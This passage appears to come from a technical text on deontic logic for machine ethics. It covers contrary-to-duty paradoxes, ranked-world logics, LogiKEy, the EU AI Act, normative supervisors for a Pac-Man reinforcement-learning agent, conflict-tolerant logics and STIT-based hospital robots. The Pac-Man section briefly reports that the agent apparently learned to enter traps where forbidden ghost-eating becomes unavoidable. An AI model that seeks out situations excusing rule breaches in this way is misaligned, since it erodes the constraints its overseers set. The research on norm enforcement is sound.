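With O inside both, the program correctly derives Oe. But because c is false, c → Or is true for every r, so the program would accept any invented rule about lawfully processed data. It would also derive O(c ∧ e), that the company ought to process the data lawfully and erase it, although the company has to erase the data only because it processed it unlawfully. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* discusses this "pragmatic oddity" using a promise, where the corresponding conclusion is that you ought to keep your promise and apologise for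 breaking it.

### Why another logic from the cube doesn't help

Nine of the cube's fifteen logics contain D, either as an axiom or because T implies it, and the contradiction follows in all of them. In the other six (K, KB, K4, K5, K45 and KB5), Oe and O¬e can both be true, but only at a world where everything is obligatory, as we saw with K. Logicians call this deontic explosion, and it explains the conclusion about Mary. Benzmüller and colleagues' published proof of that conclusion uses the premises but not axiom D, so dropping D would not have prevented it.

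The company broke one rule, and another rule sets out what it must do as a result. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that premises of this kind don't seem to describe a dilemma, so even someone who thinks duties of equal standing can conflict has no reason to drop D here.

The problem arises because SDL classifies every other world, relative to a given world, as either acceptable or unacceptable, with no degrees in between. The company processes the data lawfully in all the acceptable worlds, so a world where it breaks the rule is equally unacceptable whether it then erases the data or keeps it. A contrary-to-duty rule has to distinguish these two cases.

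Another idea is to give each duty a time, since the company must process the data lawfully first and erase it only later. This may work for data protection, but not for every contrary-to-duty obligation. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* repeats an example in which there ought to be no dogs, and there ought to be a warning sign if and only if there are dogs. If there is a dog, the breach and the duty to put up a sign exist at the same time.

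### Ranking the worlds

In the late 1960s, Danielsson and Bengt Hansson replaced the division into acceptable and unacceptable worlds with a ranking from better to worse. They also built the condition of a duty into the operator. In the dyadic obligation O(q|p), which means "given p, q is obligatory", the condition p is not the antecedent of an ordinary conditional. The truth clauses are:

- A best p-world is a world where p is true and which is at least as good as every other world where p is true.
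- O(q|p) is true if and only if q is true at every best p-world.
- Oq is short for O(q|⊤), where ⊤ is any logical truth, so Oq is true if and only if q is true at the best worlds overall.

Lennart Åqvist's system E combines this operator with □, read as "it is settled that". The formula □p is true if and only if p is true at every world, so □ obeys S5. Using S5 for □ is common in dyadic deontic logic and, as with Kanger's definition, doesn't imply that duties are always met.

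The data-protection premises become Oc, O(e|¬c), O(¬e|c) and ¬c. Suppose there are four worlds, ranked as follows, and w4 is the actual world.

| World | Does the company process d1 lawfully? | Does it erase d1? | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | Yes | No | Best |
| w2 | Yes | Yes | Second |
| w3 | No | Yes | Third |
| w4 | No | No | Worst |

All four premises are true at w4:

- Oc is true because c is true at w1, the best world overall.
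- O(¬e|c) is true because w1 is also the best world where c is true, and the company keeps the data there.
- O(e|¬c) is true because the best world where c is false is w3, and the company erases the data there.
- ¬c is true because the company processes the data unlawfully at w4.

The premises are therefore consistent. They are also independent, because any one of them can be false while the others are true. Swapping w3 and w4 in the ranking makes only O(e|¬c) false, swapping w1 and w2 makes only O(¬e|c) false, and moving w3 to the top makes only Oc false. If w1 is the actual world, only ¬c is false. *Preference Semantics for Hansson-type Dyadic Deontic Logic* (Parent 2021) gives a similar four-world model for Chisholm's example.

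The rules are premises, and a prover looks for conclusions that hold under every ranking that satisfies them, so a designer does not have to supply the ranking. When Benzmüller and colleagues encoded the data-protection rules in E, Nitpick found a model, which proves that the rules are consistent. It also found a countermodel, which shows that the rules do not imply that someone ought to kill Mary.

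Conditions on the ranking work differently from conditions on arrows in the cube. E places no conditions on the ranking, and requiring every world to be at least as good as itself, or every two worlds to be comparable, adds no theorems. But requiring the ranking to be transitive adds the theorem that if q is obligatory given p, and r is permitted given p, then q is also obligatory given p and r together.

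E also allows conditions that have no best world. Parent gives an example with two worlds where neither is at least as good as the other. There are then no best worlds, so every q is trivially true at all of them, and everything is obligatory, as in K. Designers can avoid this by adding the "limit assumption", which requires every condition that is true somewhere to have a best world. Defining a best world as one that no other world is better than would also work in this example, since both worlds would then count as best.

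Two of the bridge principles from Kanger's definition also hold in E. The first is that if q is settled, then q is obligatory under every condition. The second is that any conditional duty is itself settled, which holds because all worlds share a single ranking. Comparing duties under different laws therefore requires a logic in which the ranking can vary from world to world.

### From a conditional duty to an unconditional one

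To act on a conditional rule, a program has to know when it can drop the condition. Logicians distinguish two principles:

- Factual detachment: from p and O(q|p), infer Oq.
- Deontic detachment: from Op and O(q|p), infer Oq.

Accepting both principles brings back the contradiction, though each seems reasonable. Factual detachment derives Oe from ¬c and O(e|¬c), and deontic detachment derives O¬e from Oc and O(¬e|c). The data-protection premises are therefore inconsistent in any logic with axiom D and both principles, whatever O(q|p) means.

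Deontic detachment is valid in E, but factual detachment is not. In the ranked model, ¬c and O(e|¬c) are true at w4, but Oe is false because the company does not erase the data at w1. Deontic detachment is valid because, if p is true at all the best worlds overall, those worlds are also best p-worlds.

The premises imply O¬e in E, so a company that asks only whether it ought to erase d1 will be told to keep it. Benzmüller and colleagues put this question to the provers in SDL, but their printed tests for E omit it. The company has to ask instead what is obligatory given that it processed the data unlawfully. The answer is then O(e|¬c), which is Article 17.

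The company must also be careful about which facts it puts into the condition. O(¬e|¬c ∧ ¬e) is true in every model, because the company doesn't erase the data at any world where ¬c ∧ ¬e is true. So if the company includes its own decision not to erase the data in the condition, the program will output that the company ought not to erase it.

A common remedy is to allow factual detachment only when the condition is settled, so that □p and O(q|p) imply Oq. This principle is valid in E. The company can no longer change how it processed the data, so a program deciding what to do next can remove w1 and w2 from the model. Then □¬c is true, w3 is the best remaining world, and Oe follows. However, Oc is false in the smaller model, so it no longer represents the original breach. A program that both audits and advises the company needs the full ranking for the audit and the smaller one for the advice.

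Supporters of factual detachment doubt that a conditional duty is useful if we can't apply it when its condition is true. Many of them analyse "if p, then q is obligatory" as a counterfactual conditional with an ordinary obligation as its consequent. This makes Chisholm's sentences consistent and independent, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that the pragmatic oddity returns.

James Forrester's 1984 example is a harder case for them. If Doe kills his mother, he ought to kill her gently. Suppose Doe will kill her, although he could still refrain. Factual detachment then implies that he ought to kill her gently. The restricted principle avoids this conclusion because it is not yet settled that he will kill her.

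Dyadic obligation does not solve Ross's paradox, which Alf Ross published in 1941. The paradox comes from K's theorem Op → O(p ∨ q), by which anyone who ought to post a letter ought to post it or burn it. In E, O(e|¬c) likewise implies that the company ought to erase the data or publish it, since it does one or the other at every world where it erases the data. Some logicians accept the inference and say it sounds odd only because of how we use language, since nobody who knew that you ought to post the letter would tell you only that you ought to post it or burn it. Others reject the rule that whatever follows from something obligatory is also obligatory. A designer who keeps the rule should make sure that a planner checks its plans against all the duties together, because publishing the data fulfils the duty to erase or publish it but breaches the duty to erase it.

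### Choosing a logic by experiment

The data-protection example belongs to LogiKEy, a framework and method for building programs that reason about ethical and legal rules. It has three layers:

- Logics: SDL, E and other logics, each embedded in higher-order logic. José Carmo and Andrew Jones's dyadic logic, which a later case uses, is also here.
- Domain theories: formal versions of particular laws or ethical theories, written in one of these logics.
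- Applications: programs that use a domain theory, such as a component of a smart home that checks each action an AI planner proposes before the home carries it out.

Each layer depends on the one before it, but the designer may have to change an earlier layer, including the logic, to fix a problem in a later one.

Benzmüller and colleagues don't expect logicians to agree soon on a single best deontic logic, so they advise designers to choose by experiment. The designer lists what the rules involve, such as duties, time, or statements about all people of some kind, then picks a logic that can express them. While formalising the rules, the designer repeatedly checks that they are consistent and that the expected conclusions follow. If either check fails, the designer changes the formalisation or the logic. Switching takes fairly little work, since the whole embedding of E is about 30 lines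 of code.

Adding a new logic to the library takes more work. Someone has to prove that the embedding is faithful, meaning that a formula is valid in the logic exactly when its translation is valid in higher-order logic. Benchmark tests are still necessary because the proof doesn't rule out bugs in the code.

Experiments of this kind can expose a bad logic in milliseconds, as they did with SDL, but they test only the questions the designer thinks of. E passes the test about Mary and still implies O¬e, so a useful set of tests has to include the advice the program should give as well as absurd conclusions it should avoid.

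### The modalities of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, is a much larger test for this method. Lawniczak and Benzmüller (2025), in *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, read the Act several times to find out what a logic would have to express, and proposed logics for each feature:

| Feature | Example from the Act | Proposed logic |
|---|---|---|
| Obligations, prohibitions and permissions | "shall", "shall not", "may" | SDL |
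| Contrary-to-duty obligations | Providers must correct or withdraw a high-risk system that breaks the rules | Carmo and Jones's logic, or E |
| Duties of particular agents | Providers must have a quality management system | STIT logic |
| Beliefs | A provider has reason to think that a system breaks the rules | Epistemic logic |
| Time | Importers must check a system before putting it on the market | Tense logic |
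| Exceptions | Police may not use real-time remote biometric identification in public, except for certain purposes | Non-monotonic logic, where new information can overturn a conclusion |
| Vagueness | "to the extent to which" | Fuzzy logic, where truth comes in degrees |

The contrary-to-duty obligation comes from Article 20. To give it the form of Chisholm's puzzle, Lawniczak and Benzmüller add a premise that the provider of a compliant system must not take corrective action. They acknowledge that "need not" may be a better reading. If r means "the provider takes corrective action" and c now means "the system complies", the "need not" premise is c → ¬Or. After a breach, SDL then derives Oc and Or, which are consistent, although the pragmatic oddity remains. Whether Article 20 rules out SDL therefore depends partly on how we interpret the law.

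Article 20 applies to providers who "consider or have reason to consider" that their system breaks the rules. The paper stresses that the provider may be wrong. It names S4 and S5 as popular epistemic logics, but both contain axiom T, under which anything believed is true. A program that used either to model belief would therefore infer from a provider's mistaken suspicion that the system did break the rules. KD45 avoids this error because it does not contain T.

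Sometimes one agent's breach creates a duty for another. Under Article 36, if a "notified body" (an organisation that assesses whether AI systems comply) stops meeting the requirements that apply to it, the authority responsible for it must restrict, suspend or withdraw its designation. A logic with a single O and no way to name agents can't express who has this duty.

Lawniczak and Benzmüller tested only part of the table. They encoded Article 5, on prohibited uses of AI, in SDL, and they encoded several contrary-to-duty obligations in Carmo and Jones's logic. The tools handled both correctly.

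Adding agents was harder. For a STIT logic with time, the provers proved most of the axioms, but Nitpick found no model, presumably because all the models are infinite. The researchers then extended Carmo and Jones's logic in two ways. When each type of agent had its own obligation operator, Nitpick found models with up to two worlds, and contrary-to-duty obligations worked. When a single operator took the agent as an input, designers could state rules for more specific groups, but the logic handled contrary-to-duty obligations poorly and Nitpick found no model with more than one world. A one-world model can't represent a neglected duty, so it is weak evidence that such a logic is usable.

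### Duties as constraints

*Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* instead uses answer set programming, a form of logic programming. A solver searches for answer sets, which are collections of statements that fit all the rules of a program. Answer set programming has two kinds of negation. "Not p" is true when the program can't prove p, and "-p" is true when it can prove that p is false.

*Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* turns a duty into a constraint that rejects answer sets. For Op, the solver rejects any answer set in which it can't prove p. The constraint doesn't help to prove p, so the program never infers that someone has fulfilled a duty merely because the duty exists. To allow for a breach, the designer adds an exception that switches off the constraint. Applied to the data-protection rules, the paper's treatment of Chisholm's puzzle gives this program:

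1. Reject any answer set without c, unless it contains -c.
2. Reject any answer set that contains c but not -e.
3. Reject any answer set that contains -c but not e.
4. Add the fact -c.

If the solver can assume either e or -e, the only remaining answer set contains -c and e, meaning that the company has processed the data unlawfully and erases it. The program therefore gives the right advice without a ranking or the need to choose a condition for the question.

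However, the program treats a breached duty the same way as a duty that doesn't apply. It uses the same kind of constraint in another of the paper's examples, where the rule against eating with your fingers lapses when someone serves you asparagus. Eating asparagus with your fingers breaks no rule, but the company did break one. The designer can give each exception a name that appears in the answer set, as the paper does for a borrower who returns a car late because of illness. Someone then has to decide which names stand for breaches and which for legitimate exceptions.

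The program also allows only the breaches that the designer planned for. If the company processes the data unlawfully and then refuses to erase it, -e is also a fact. Constraint 3 has no exception, so the program has no answer set and can't represent what happened. The designer has to write an exception for each duty that someone might breach, including duties that arise from earlier breaches. In E, this situation is world w4, where all the premises are true and the company has broken two rules.

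## A game-playing agent whose duties conflict

In the data-protection example, the duties clashed only after the company had broken a rule. Duties can also clash when nobody has done anything wrong, for example when two people give a robot opposite orders. A designer then needs a logic that can represent the clash and a procedure for choosing what to do. A version of the game Pac-Man is a small test case, because its rules sometimes forbid every move the player can make.

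### Pac-Man and the normative supervisor

Pac-Man moves through a maze eating food pellets while two ghosts, one blue and one orange, wander at random. Pac-Man earns 10 points for each pellet and loses one point for each move. Eating all 97 pellets wins the game and earns another 500 points. If a ghost catches Pac-Man, the game ends. But when Pac-Man eats a power pellet, the ghosts become "scared", and Pac-Man can eat them for 200 points each.

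Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, trained an agent on 250 games by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions pay off. The reward was the score, so the agent learned to eat ghosts. The researchers then imposed a "vegan" rule against eating ghosts, or a "vegetarian" rule that protects only the blue one. A separate program, the normative supervisor, enforces the rule at every step:

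1. The supervisor receives the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, whether the ghosts are scared, and the available actions, which can include north, south, east, west and stop.
2. It translates these facts and the rules into formulas. Extra rules link eating to moving. For example, if a scared ghost could reach the cell to the north on its next move, then moving north counts as eating it.
3. A theorem prover works out which actions are forbidden, and the supervisor removes them from the list.
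4. The agent picks the remaining action with the highest expected score.

The table gives the results of 1,000 games under each set of rules.

| Rules | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts eaten per game | Orange ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1,607.6 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Vegan | 90.7% | 1,209.9 | 0.023 | 0.020 |
| Vegetarian | 89.3% | 1,343.8 | 0 | 0.79 |
| Vegan, with no rule after the first breach | 91.4% | 1,231.7 | 0.048 | 0.049 |
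| Vegan, and keep off the power pellets | 13.9% | 28.4 | 0 | 0 |

The vegan rule nearly eliminated ghost-eating and hardly changed the number of wins. Most of the lost points had come from eating ghosts. However, a second agent, whose training did not distinguish scared ghosts from dangerous ones, ate only 0.067 ghosts per game without a supervisor. The supervisor's main advantages are that it records why each breach happened and lets designers change the rules without retraining the agent.

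### When every move breaks a rule

Pac-Man still ate about 43 ghosts in the 1,000 vegan games. According to the supervisor's records, nearly all the breaches happened when Pac-Man was in a passage with a scared ghost on each side, where it might eat a ghost whether it moved or stayed still. Neufeld and colleagues prove that the only other trap is a dead end with a scared ghost at the entrance.

In a trap, the supervisor scores each available action to find the lesser evil. It assumes the action is obligatory, counts the rules that apply, and subtracts those the assumption overrides. It passes the highest-scoring actions to the agent, which picks the one with the highest expected reward. In one recorded trap, the vegan rule did not distinguish stopping from going east or west. After the researchers added a contrary-to-duty obligation that if Pac-Man eats a ghost, it must do so while standing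 still, the supervisor recommended only stopping.

Another remedy is to keep Pac-Man out of traps by forbidding it to enter cells with power pellets, so that the ghosts never become scared. With this ban, Pac-Man ate no ghosts but won only 13.9% of its games. The ban gave the ghosts more places to corner it. The agent had also learned to play without the ban, so it sometimes stood still next to a forbidden cell until a ghost caught it.

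When the researchers lifted the vegan rule after the first breach, they counted 55 breaches and 97 ghosts eaten. They suggest that the points for later ghosts taught the agent to get into traps. The rise in breaches from 43 to 55 is small enough that it could be chance, but any agent that keeps learning from rewards its rules forbid it to seek runs this risk. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, instead used the supervisor during training to decide when to punish the agent.

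### Why conflicts break every logic of the cube

If n, s and t stand for going north, going south and stopping, the rules in the trap give O¬n, O¬s and O¬t. No two of these duties have the form Op and O¬p, and Pac-Man can obey any one of them. Joining them gives O(¬n ∧ ¬s ∧ ¬t), which Pac-Man can't obey because it has to do one of the three. In SDL with the bridge principle Op → ◊p, this is a contradiction. The supervisor's logic has no rule for joining duties, so it represents the trap without contradiction.

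For a direct conflict, suppose one manager orders the robot to report the fault in its arm and another orders it not to. If both orders create duties, then Op and O¬p. In SDL this is a contradiction, because axiom D turns Op into ¬O¬p. As the data-protection example showed, dropping D only makes everything obligatory. The derivation works in K, and therefore in every logic of the cube:

1. p → (¬p → (p ∧ ¬p)), a law of propositional logic.
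2. O(p → (¬p → (p ∧ ¬p))), by necessitation.
3. Op → (O¬p → O(p ∧ ¬p)), by distribution, used twice.
4. O(p ∧ ¬p), from step 3 and the two duties.
5. (p ∧ ¬p) → q, a law of propositional logic.
6. O(p ∧ ¬p) → Oq, by necessitation and distribution.
7. Oq, from steps 4 and 6.

Here q can be anything, such as "the robot sets fire to the factory". The proof depends on two principles:

- Joining: from Op and Oq, infer O(p ∧ q). Steps 1 to 4 use this.
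- Closure: if p → q is a theorem, then from Op infer Oq. Steps 5 to 7 use this.

K implies both principles, so a logic that lacks either one is "non-normal". A paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not imply everything, can also block step 5, but it changes the logic of "not" and "and" as well as the logic of duty.

### Are there real conflicts of duty?

Goble (2009) observes in *Normative Conflicts and The Logic of 'Ought'* that conflicts seem common, yet SDL makes them logically impossible. Philosophers disagree about whether the appearance is misleading or the logic is wrong.

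Bernard Williams argued in 1965 that conflicting duties are more like conflicting desires than conflicting beliefs. When we find that two of our beliefs can't both be true, we give one up and have no reason to miss it. But someone who breaks one promise to keep a more important one may reasonably regret the broken promise, even if that was the right choice. Williams took this to suggest that the duty to keep it was still in force. In 1973, Bas van Fraassen also argued that a logic of "ought" should leave room for such conflicts.

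Ruth Barcan Marcus argued in 1980 that a moral code can lead to conflicts and still be consistent. On Marcus's account, rules are consistent if there is a possible world in which everyone obeys all of them. "Keep your promises" passes this test even though two promises can unexpectedly clash. The vegan rule passes too, because Pac-Man can complete a game without eating a ghost. Marcus concluded that we also have a duty to arrange our lives so that conflicts are rare. The ban on power pellets applies the same idea to Pac-Man and shows how much an agent can give up by avoiding conflicts.

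The best argument for D starts from two principles that are hard to give up. Under the first, called joining, if I ought to bring my passport and I ought to bring my ticket, I ought to bring both. Under the second, if I ought to do something, I can do it. If duties conflict, so that Op and O¬p both hold, joining yields O(p ∧ ¬p), and by the second principle it would have to be possible both to do p and not to do it. Williams accepted that the two principles together rule out conflicts, and he rejected joining.

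Defenders of D also have an explanation for regret. In 1930, W. D. Ross distinguished prima facie duties, which can conflict, from what a person ought to do all things considered. An outweighed prima facie duty can still leave us owing an apology, although we did nothing wrong. This explanation is less convincing when neither duty outweighs the other, as in Marcus's example of identical twins, only one of whom can be saved. Defenders of D can answer that the only duty here is to save one twin or the other. Their opponents find it hard to believe that the rescuer had no duty to the twin who died.

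Both sides accept that rules or prima facie duties can conflict, so a designer needs a way to represent such conflicts whichever side is right. They disagree about whether Op and O¬p can both still hold after everything has been weighed. This matters more for an auditor than for a planner, because the planner must choose one action either way, while the auditor has to decide whether to record the failure to fulfil the other duty as a breach.

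### Giving up joining

Brian Chellas's minimal deontic logic has closure but not joining. Its models replace the arrows from each world with a list of sets of worlds, and Op is true at a world if the set of all p-worlds is on that world's list. Chellas requires that the empty set is never on the list, so no contradiction is obligatory, and that if a set is on the list, so is every larger set that contains it, which gives closure.

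Suppose there are four worlds, one for each combination of p (the robot reports the fault) and q (it sets fire to the factory). The list at the actual world contains the pair of p-worlds, the pair of ¬p-worlds, and every larger set. Then:

- Op and O¬p are both true, because both pairs are on the list.
- O(p ∧ ¬p) is false, because p ∧ ¬p is true at no world and the empty set is not on the list.
- Oq is false, because the set of q-worlds contains only one world from each pair.

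In K, axiom D, which rules out conflicting duties, is equivalent to ¬O(p ∧ ¬p), which rules out impossible ones. In the logic used here, ¬O(p ∧ ¬p) is a law but D is not, so a designer can rule out impossible duties while allowing conflicting ones. Goble's *Preference Semantics for Deontic Logic Part I* (2003) shows that a ranking of worlds can also support a logic that allows conflicts, as long as the ranking isn't required to have a best world.

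Without joining, however, some good inferences fail. If the robot ought to report by radio or by cable, and it ought not to use the radio, it ought to use the cable. Deriving this requires joining the two duties. Van Fraassen proposed joining duties only when they are consistent with each other, which permits this inference and blocks O(p ∧ ¬p). But if closure is also unrestricted, nearly everything becomes obligatory again:

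1. O(p ∨ q), from Op by closure.
2. O((p ∨ q) ∧ ¬p), by joining step 1 with O¬p, which is allowed if q can be true without p.
3. Oq, by closure.

The derivation fails if all joining must come before any use of closure. *Two-Phase Deontic Logic* (van der Torre and Tan, 2000) develops a logic of this kind, where using one rule can block the later use of another.

In October 2026, Engesser and Ciabattoni proposed a simpler logic in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*. They start from Chellas's logic but do not allow O or F ("it is forbidden that") to apply to compounds formed with "and" or "or". The logic therefore cannot express a single duty that joins two others with "and", or the duty in Ross's paradox to post the letter or burn it. A sentence can be both obligatory and forbidden without contradiction, and reasoning about duties reduces to ordinary propositional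 logic. The designer lists conditional rules and gives each a weight, and the program chooses the decision whose broken rules have the lowest total weight.

Their logic also has a KD45 belief operator for each agent, because an agent may not know which rules apply. In their example, a car ought to move right if an emergency vehicle is approaching (weight 1), and must not move right if a cyclist is there (weight 2). The car correctly believes that an emergency vehicle is approaching. The table shows the weight of the rules the car would break.

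| Decision | Cyclist on the right | No cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| Move right | 2 | 0 |
| Don't move right | 1 | 1 |

If the car can't tell whether there is a cyclist, the program compares the worst cases and doesn't move the car right. When there is no cyclist, this breaks a rule unnecessarily. Engesser and Ciabattoni suggest writing the car's beliefs into the rules so that the rules never conflict. The car must not move right if it can't rule out a cyclist, and it ought to move right only if it believes an emergency vehicle is coming and can rule out a cyclist.

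The two researchers prove that if all the rules depend only on the agent's beliefs and those beliefs are true, the decision the agent judges best is in fact the best. Standard optimisation programs could find this decision, although the researchers have yet to build and test such a system. The weights also have to be chosen carefully, because enough minor breaches can outweigh a serious one.

### Weakening closure

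The second approach keeps joining but restricts closure. According to a review of *A logic for deontic dilemmas*, Goble proposes that if p → q is a theorem, then so is Pp → (Op → Oq). This means we can infer Oq from Op only when p is also permitted.

For the robot with opposite orders, joining still gives O(p ∧ ¬p). To get from there to Oq, we would also need P(p ∧ ¬p), which means that a contradiction is permitted, and neither order implies this. Nor can we infer O(p ∨ q) from Op, because O¬p means that p is not permitted. The conflict therefore does not make every q obligatory. But with unrestricted joining, the robot has a duty to do something impossible, which anyone who believes that "ought" implies "can" will reject.

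The restriction also affects duties that don't conflict with any others. Suppose the robot ought to report the fault and wait, O(p ∧ w). In SDL, Op follows by closure. Under Goble's rule, it follows only if the robot is also permitted to do both, P(p ∧ w). Without axiom D, the duty no longer guarantees this permission, so the designer has to add it as a premise. In *Tolerating Deontic Conflicts by Adaptively Restricting Inheritance*, Strasser, Beirlaen and Meheus (2012) strengthen Goble's logics so that users don't have to add these premises. New information can overturn conclusions drawn in the strengthened logics.

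### Letting some rules defeat others

The designers of the Pac-Man supervisor chose defeasible deontic logic, which ranks rules and lets an exception cancel a duty that would otherwise follow. No logic in the cube allows this, because adding premises never removes a conclusion. Neufeld and colleagues also wanted a logic that could handle contrary-to-duty obligations, adapt easily to new rules, let people trace how a conclusion was reached, and run quickly. The time needed to draw conclusions grows only in proportion to the size of the rules and facts, and it averaged 1.1 milliseconds in the vegan games.

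The logic has three kinds of rule. A strict rule has no exceptions. A defeasible rule holds unless something overrides it. A "defeater" blocks a conclusion without supporting the opposite one, which makes it suitable for permissions. The designers used a defeater to lift the ban on eating ghosts after the first breach. The vegan rule creates no direct conflict on its own, and they made it defeasible only in case someone later added a rule that conflicted with it.

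Suppose the robot has two defeasible rules, and the second outranks the first:

- If its arm is faulty, it ought to report the fault.
- If radio silence is in force, it ought not to report the fault.

To derive a duty, the prover needs a strict or defeasible rule for it whose condition is met. Every rule for the opposite conclusion must also either have an unmet condition or be defeated by a higher-ranked rule whose condition is met. If the arm is faulty during radio silence, O¬p follows because the second rule defeats the first. Op does not follow, because nothing defeats the second rule. When radio silence ends, the second rule no longer applies and Op follows.

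If the facts and strict rules are consistent and the ranking has no cycles, the prover never derives both Op and O¬p. The rules can therefore conflict while the conclusions still satisfy axiom D. Ross similarly distinguished prima facie duties from what one ought to do in the end.

If the designer forgets to rank the two rules, neither duty follows. Neufeld and colleagues call an action weakly permitted when its prohibition does not follow, so by their definition the robot may report the fault or not. The unresolved conflict then looks the same as a free choice, and an auditor would find no breach. Governatori and Mullins ask in *Deontic Closure and Conflict in Legal Reasoning* whether a logic for law should derive permissions from conflicting norms in this way.

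Ranking also works in answer set programming. In *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023) built an alternative supervisor that gives each duty a priority level and a weight within that level. It satisfies duties at higher levels first, so no number of minor duties can outweigh a major one unless the designer puts them on the same level. For example, when a child has an emergency, the duty to help outranks a promise to meet a friend for dinner, so the program derives only the duty to help.

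In 1,000 vegan games under this supervisor, Pac-Man ate an average of 0.031 ghosts per game. Hatschka and colleagues also tested rules that conflict more directly. The top-ranked rule was to protect the blue ghost. The lower-ranked rules were to protect the orange ghost until Pac-Man had eaten any ghost, and to stop for one move after eating one. Under these rules, Pac-Man ate an average of 0.002 blue ghosts and 0.043 orange ghosts per game, as expected from the ranking.

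*A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning* (Piazza and Sabatini, December 2025) proposes a system with no O operator. It treats norms as rules of inference that apply unless something blocks them. For instance, the rule that one ought to return what one has borrowed is blocked if the lender of a weapon has since gone mad. When two unblocked rules conflict, default logic produces alternative consistent sets of conclusions, called extensions. For the robot with opposite orders, one extension contains p and another contains ¬p.

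Piazza and Sabatini accept any conclusion that appears in at least one extension. They therefore accept both p and ¬p as requirements, but never p ∧ ¬p, which has the same effect as giving up joining. They argue that a more sceptical policy would discard too many duties. A robot using their system still needs a way to choose between extensions.

Ranking rules by hand becomes laborious as their number grows. Specificity offers a way to rank some of them automatically, since a rule for a special case usually overrides a general one. The ranked worlds of Åqvist's system E handle this badly. In the asparagus example, the general rule is O¬f, where f is "you eat with your fingers", and the exception is O(f|a). In E they imply O¬a, that you ought not to be served asparagus:

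1. Suppose asparagus is served at one of the best worlds overall.
2. That world is then also one of the best worlds where asparagus is served, so you eat with your fingers there, by O(f|a).
3. But you don't eat with your fingers at any of the best worlds overall, by O¬f.
4. So asparagus is served at none of the best worlds, which is O¬a.

In April 2026, Parent, in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)*, proposed ranking worlds twice, once by how good they are and once by how normal they are. Eating asparagus can then be unusual without being bad. In the ranking by goodness, a world does not lose points for breaking a general rule if it obeys a more specific rule that overrides it. Eating asparagus with your fingers is therefore as good as eating something else with a fork. One rule overrides another when three conditions hold:

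- The two rules demand incompatible things.
- The overriding rule has a more specific condition.
- Obeying the general rule is compatible with the specific rule's condition.

The third condition keeps contrary-to-duty obligations from cancelling the duties they depend on. "If you kill, kill gently" does not override "don't kill", because nobody can kill and also obey the rule against killing. The robot's opposite orders don't override each other either, because they apply in the same circumstances and neither is more specific. Someone still has to decide which manager the robot should obey.

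## Hospital robots with a code of ethics

Pac-Man's supervisor only has to determine what one agent may do. When several robots work together, a program must also represent which robot has each duty and whether that robot can fulfil it without help. SDL can't do this, because its O operator applies to states of affairs without specifying who is responsible for them. In 2005, Konstantine Arkoudas, Selmer Bringsjord and Paul Bello used Athena, a system for writing and checking proofs, to encode a logic with operators for individual agents.

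In *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) propose that a robot should act only if there is a proof that the action is permissible under a code of ethics that people have chosen. If the program can't determine whether an action is permissible, the robot stops and consults its human overseers. The paper illustrates this with an imaginary hospital.

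### Two robots and four codes

Robots R1 and R2 work overnight in an intensive care unit. R1 looks after patient H1, who is on life support but is expected to recover. R2 looks after H2, who is in severe pain and needs a very expensive drug. R1 could end H1's life support without permission, to obtain organs for five people who will soon die without them. R2 could delay H2's drug to save the hospital money.

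Let k stand for "H1 stays on life support" and m for "H2 gets the drug on time". Bringsjord and his co-authors rank the four outcomes with symbols such as +!! and −!, because with numbers they might seem to be assuming a utilitarian theory.

| | R2 gives the drug on time (m) | R2 delays it (¬m) |
|---|---|---|
| R1 keeps life support on (k) | Best (+!!) | Second (−) |
| R1 ends life support (¬k) | Third (−!) | Worst (−!!) |

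There are four candidate codes. Their names have nothing to do with the operator O.

| Code | R1's duty | R2's duty | Does the best outcome follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | End life support | None stated | No |
| J* | End life support | Delay the drug | No |
| O | None stated | Give the drug on time | No |
| O* | Keep life support on | Give the drug on time | Yes |

The prover takes each code in turn and tries to prove that the best outcome will occur. For code O*, the proof is short:

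1. R1 ought to keep life support on, and R2 ought to give the drug on time, by code O*.
2. Both robots do so, by an assumption that they fulfil their duties.
3. The best outcome occurs, by the ranking.

A "no" means only that the best outcome doesn't follow. Under code O, R1 might still keep life support on, but the code doesn't require it.

### Histories, choices and duties

The logic belongs to a family called STIT, short for "seeing to it that". Its worlds are histories, which are complete courses of events. Histories that pass through the same moment share a past and then branch. Each action available to an agent at that moment corresponds to a group of histories, and by acting, the agent rules out all the other groups. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2019), in *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts*, give truth clauses that amount to the following for R1:

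- □p is true if p is true on every history through the moment. In other words, p is settled, whatever anyone does now.
- [1]p, "R1 sees to it that p", is true if p is true on every history that R1's actual choice leaves open.
- O₁p, "R1 ought to see to it that p", is true if p is true on every history in each of R1's best available actions.

The accessibility relations for □ and [1] are equivalence relations, so both operators obey S5. Axiom T is right for both, since if something is settled, it is true, and if R1 sees to something, it happens. STIT also requires the agents' choices to be independent, so that every combination of available actions is possible.

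In the hospital, each cell of the outcome table is a history. R1 chooses the row and R2 chooses the column. Suppose they choose the top left cell. Then [1]k is true, because k is true throughout the top row, but [2]k is false, because k is false at the bottom of R2's column. Let b stand for "the best outcome occurs". Then b is true because the robots achieve the best outcome together, but [1]b and [2]b are both false because neither robot could have guaranteed it alone.

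To derive the robots' duties from the ranking, Ramírez Abarca and Broersen count one action as at least as good as another if every history in the first is at least as good as every history in the second. R1's top row contains the two best outcomes, so keeping life support on is better than ending it, and O₁k is true. R2's left column contains the best and third-best outcomes, while the right column contains the second-best and worst. Neither column is better by this test, so both of R2's actions count as best and R2 has no duty to give the drug on time.

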